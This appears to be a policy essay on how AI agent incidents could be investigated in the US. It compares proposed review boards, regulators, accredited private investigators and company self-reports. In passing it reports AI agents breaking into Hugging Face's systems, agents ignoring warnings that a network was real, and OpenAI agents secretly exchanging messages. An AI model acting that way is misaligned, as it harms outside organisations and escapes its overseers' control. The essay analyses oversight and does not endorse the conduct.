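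Markey's board might be able to investigate the attack on Hugging Face as part of the board's supply chain work, since other developers download models and data from the company. It could also call the attack a near miss if a federal agency had narrowly escaped it. OpenAI's lawyers would contest either reading. It would be odd to create an investigative board in response to these hacks without making clear that it can investigate them.

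A simpler test would be based on what the agent did, regardless of the victim. An agent that enters a small company's network because it ignores signs that the network is real could do the same at a power plant, so the small company's case is worth investigating before something terrible happens.

### The House bill on cyber and AI incidents

The bipartisan House bill appeared in November, in the week after the outages at Microsoft, the FAA and other organizations. It would create one review board for both cyber and AI incidents, DiMolfetta reported on November 18. Lawmakers also proposed safeguards for the federal government's own AI agents and closer coordination between CISA and technology companies.

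A practical reason to have one board for both cyber and AI incidents is that it could open a review before knowing whether an AI agent was involved. In the five days between Hugging Face's disclosure and OpenAI's, a board with authority only over AI agents might not have known whether it had a case. Similarly, Paul Rosenzweig wanted somebody to find out whether AI had played any part in the November outages.

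AI might get too little attention. Tracing a stolen signing key takes different skills from studying why a model produced reasons to disregard a warning, and a small staff might be good at only one of these tasks.

### Senator Warner's Artificial Intelligence Risk Board

In July, Warner, a Virginia Democrat, proposed a different kind of body, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Board. The U.S. Senate's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (2026) would place it within NIST. The board would work out how to tell when a model is capable enough to pose a serious national risk. It would also write best practices on security, screening employees with access to AI systems, and how much developers should spend on safety research. The bill does not direct the board to investigate incidents or give it subpoena power.

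Under a separate section of the bill, NIST and CISA would let companies, public bodies, civil society groups and researchers voluntarily report confirmed or suspected AI incidents, and NIST would keep a public database of them. For each incident, NIST's director would have to identify causes in the AI system, in how it was deployed and in how it was operated. Those categories are sensible, but the director would have to rely on whatever people chose to send, and would have to consult the developer before publishing anything about a safety incident.

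The definition of a safety incident usefully covers any event that "materially increases" the risk of an AI system endangering life, health, property or the environment, so it could include a near miss. In early July, OpenAI discovered that its agents were secretly exchanging messages. That might well have counted as a safety incident, although OpenAI would not have had to report it.

Another part of the bill could unintentionally help investigators. Developers would have to give the National Security Agency access to each frontier model, including its weights, at least 21 days before release, or face fines of at least $100,000 a day. If the agency kept a copy, an investigator might later have the exact model that caused an incident. This would not help with models that are never released, such as the OpenAI prototype behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

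Warner's rules on membership are worth borrowing, though. Members would have to publicly disclose their relevant financial and employment ties, and could not take part in a decision that would directly and materially benefit them or their employer. The Board's members disclosed such ties on a confidential form.

To keep seats from staying empty, the bill also has the chair nominate a replacement when a member leaves early, and the remaining members vote on the nominee. This would work if one member resigned, but not if an administration dismissed every member on the same day, because nobody would be left to vote. The commerce secretary could also remove an unwelcome member by barring them from classified information. The secretary decides whether to do so within 60 days of a member's first appointment, and anyone barred loses the seat. The bill lists no grounds for the decision.

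None of the three American proposals had become law by early December 2026. Any bills that Congress has not passed when its current term ends on January 3, 2027 will lapse, so the sponsors will probably have to reintroduce them.

### How they compare with the Board

A dash means that Johnson's article on Markey's bill gives no detail on the point. The table omits the House bill because DiMolfetta's summary covers only its general purpose.

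| | The Board | Australia's Cyber Incident Review Board | EU review mechanism | Markey's board | Warner's Risk Board |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Executive order | Act of parliament | EU regulation | Bill | Bill |
| Removal of members | At any time | By the minister, on grounds such as misbehavior | No members; ENISA does the work | Five-year terms, but removal rules — | For breaking conflict rules or lacking clearance |
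| Who picks cases | The president or DHS officials | Several people can refer one, but the minister approves the terms | The Commission or national crisis officials, if the countries concerned agree | — | No cases |
| Compulsion | None | Documents | None | Subpoenas | None |
| Staff | Borrowed from CISA | Borrowed from Home Affairs, plus experts | ENISA's own | Its own technical staff | A designated federal officer |
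| Conflicts of interest | Recusal, with confidential disclosure | Members disclose interests | People consulted disclose conflicts | — | Recusal, with public disclosure |
| Publication | "Whenever possible" | Required, without sensitive material | Optional | — | Public notice and minutes, with some closed sessions |
| Duty to answer recommendations | None | None | None | — | None |

Markey's proposal looks the strongest on staffing and the power to compel cooperation. Its permanent investigators might matter more than its fixed terms for members, since fixed terms did not protect members of the NTSB or the privacy board from removal.

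### Would a review come too late?

The Board's three reviews took between four and a half and eight months. If a similar review had begun on July 16, 2026, when Hugging Face disclosed its break-in, it would have ended between late November 2026 and mid-March 2027. AI developers replace their models in about the time such a review takes. By the time Anthropic published its simulations of the Claude Mythos 5 break-in, it had newer models to compare, and they behaved differently.

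Aviation investigators can take longer than AI investigators because aircraft stay in service for decades. On January 29, 2025, an Army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport. The NTSB issued its final report on February 17, 2026, almost 13 months later, according to the House Armed Services Committee's *Aviation Safety Bill to Address Factors in DCA Crash* (2026). Both types of aircraft were still flying. If an AI investigation took that long, the model involved might no longer be available.

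At a House Oversight Committee hearing on December 2, Representative Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, made the related complaint that if a rule takes two or three years to write, the technology "will probably look entirely different" by the time the rule takes effect. *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* (Johnson, 2026) also quotes Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a nonprofit that favors relying on existing law. Chilson traced the hacks to human decisions, noting that "people designed the sandboxes, issued the credentials, set the objectives" and supervised the tests.

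Chilson was arguing for holding companies responsible under existing law, but the point also supports a slow review. A company can retire a model and keep the practices that made it dangerous. Anthropic and its supplier misunderstood each other about internet access, and OpenAI started a large test days after a security incident. Either mistake could happen again with a new model. Findings about one model's willingness to ignore a warning would become outdated much sooner, so a review should reach those first.

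An investigator can also release some findings before the final report. In March 2025, less than six weeks after the collision, the NTSB urgently recommended restricting a helicopter route near the airport, and the FAA did so within days. In August 2026, an AI board could have warned every developer about the internet access problem, then spent the following months on the harder question of why the models had carried on.

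### Who would understand the evidence?

Malware analysts and forensic experts could reconstruct how OpenAI's agents moved through Hugging Face's systems, as Hugging Face itself did. They would be less prepared to explain why so many agents joined in, because that requires rerunning the model, and most people who can design and interpret such reruns work for a handful of developers.

The NTSB deals with a similar shortage by letting manufacturers, airlines and unions supply experts. These parties often have opposing interests, which helps the investigation. If an engine maker blames the pilots, the pilots' union will look for a fault in the engine. In an AI agent incident, a single developer may have built the model, run the test and kept the logs, and the other participants in the investigation may not know enough to contradict it.

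Some cases would be easier to investigate because more than one organization was involved. Anthropic and Irregular each had a reason to scrutinize the other's part in their misunderstanding, and Hugging Face had its own records of what OpenAI's agents did. The UK AI Security Institute also shows that a government can hire people who understand these systems. But an investigator could not always rely on another well-informed party to challenge a company's account, and borrowing experts from a competitor would create the same kind of conflicts of interest that the Board had.

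Subpoenas would solve only part of this problem. A board could use one to obtain an activity log or have an engineer explain it, but it is much less clear that a subpoena, or an Australian order for documents, could make a developer restart a locked prototype and run it 300 times under conditions the investigator chose. A board without that power could have every document it asked for and still be unable to test the developer's explanation.

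### Recommendations with nobody to answer them

After the Washington collision, the NTSB (2026) issued 74 findings and 50 recommendations. The transportation secretary must respond to the recommendations addressed to the department. Within five weeks of the final report, House members had revised a bill to require the Transportation Department, the Defense Department and the FAA to act. The House Armed Services Committee said the bill addressed all 50 recommendations. Congress may still weaken the bill or fail to pass it, but it is clear which agencies run the airspace and can change how aircraft use it.

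The United States has no agency like the FAA for AI. If a board recommended that developers physically separate their hacking tests from the internet, each company could decide whether to comply. A company that complied might have to test more slowly while a competitor kept testing at the same speed. The FAA can prevent this disadvantage among airlines by imposing a requirement on all of them.

Microsoft accepted every recommendation that applied to it after the Board's third review, so public pressure can work on a company that has government customers and has been embarrassed by a report. Expecting every developer to respond the same way would be risky.

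Johnson describes an outline of the SAFE AI Act, by two Democrats and a Republican in the House, which would require developers to publish and enforce safety frameworks and would set civil penalties for violations. A regulator enforcing that law could turn a board's recommendations into requirements. An easier first step would be to copy the NTSB's rule on replies and apply it to companies. Recommendations would not be binding, but a developer named in one would have to accept it or explain publicly why not.

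### An inquiry by a regulator

The AI Kill Switch Act, a bipartisan House bill, would let regulators stop a dangerous model without waiting for a review board to finish its interviews. According to the Office of Rep. Lieu, companies would have to report some kinds of incident to DHS and keep the evidence, such as the model's weights and its telemetry (the technical data a system records as it runs). Regulators could then limit the model's abilities or access, suspend it or shut it down, depending on the threat.

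The best argument for this is that investigators who found a model still attacking outsiders could require a fix instead of only recommending one. It could also save the years needed to build another institution. Chilson wanted the Federal Trade Commission to use the powers it already had, which include investigating products for deceptive trade practices, and Burlison wanted to know where existing laws fell short before Congress wrote more.

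An engineer whose answers could lead to the shutdown of the company's main product has good reason to be guarded. Senator Josh Hawley's suggestion of making developers criminally liable for hacks by their agents would make engineers more guarded still. A regulator that investigated an incident would also be investigating itself if it had approved a bad test or ignored a warning. An emergency power to stop a model is useful, but it should be held by someone other than the investigators who need engineers to speak frankly.

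### Accredited private investigators

METR and Redwood Research had people inside OpenAI within weeks of the Hugging Face attack, faster than any new federal agency could have. But they worked under an agreement that let OpenAI limit what they studied and published.

Accreditation could fix much of that. A government would publish a list of approved investigators and set standard terms for their access, questions and reports. A developer could then choose a firm from the list but could not negotiate a narrower inquiry. The payment card industry already does roughly this. After a theft of card data, the card companies can require a shop to hire a forensic firm from an approved list.

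A draft bill in Congress called the Great American AI Act would certify independent organizations to audit AI developers, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Auditors check whether safeguards meet a standard, while investigators ask why they failed. Some firms could do both, but not for the same client, because a firm that approved a company's tests should not investigate how an agent later got out of them.

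Funding is the remaining difficulty, because an investigator known for harsh reports may struggle to find work if the developer pays. Paying investigators from a shared fund and having an official assign each case would remove the most obvious pressure to be lenient, but it would not enlarge the pool of qualified people, many of whom have worked for a developer or hope to work with one again.

The draft would also have the Government Accountability Office (GAO) audit how well developers protect their model weights. GAO is also worth considering as an incident investigator. It has permanent staff and answers to Congress, and the president cannot dismiss its head, so it would have survived the dismissals of January 2025. But it usually examines government programs, and it did not interview Microsoft for its study of the SolarWinds campaign.

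### Reports by the companies themselves

Most incidents will be too small for any of these investigators. A board with a few dozen staff could look closely at perhaps two or three cases a year, and only the companies could examine the rest.

Companies can also work fast, as Anthropic did in July. The public learned more about Anthropic's models from the company's later experiments than an outsider with a subpoena could have learned in the same time. Requiring companies to report such findings would cost the government little.

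American nuclear plants offer a precedent. Their operators must send the Nuclear Regulatory Commission a written report on certain events within 60 days, including the known causes and what they have done to prevent a repeat. The commission can send its own inspectors if an event is serious or the explanation looks doubtful, so operators know that someone qualified may check their report.

In the United States, nobody with comparable authority checks AI developers' reports. That was a serious gap in July, when Anthropic blamed its test setup and only its own further work showed that the models were also at fault. A company in more financial trouble, or with a less curious research team, could have stopped after the first report.
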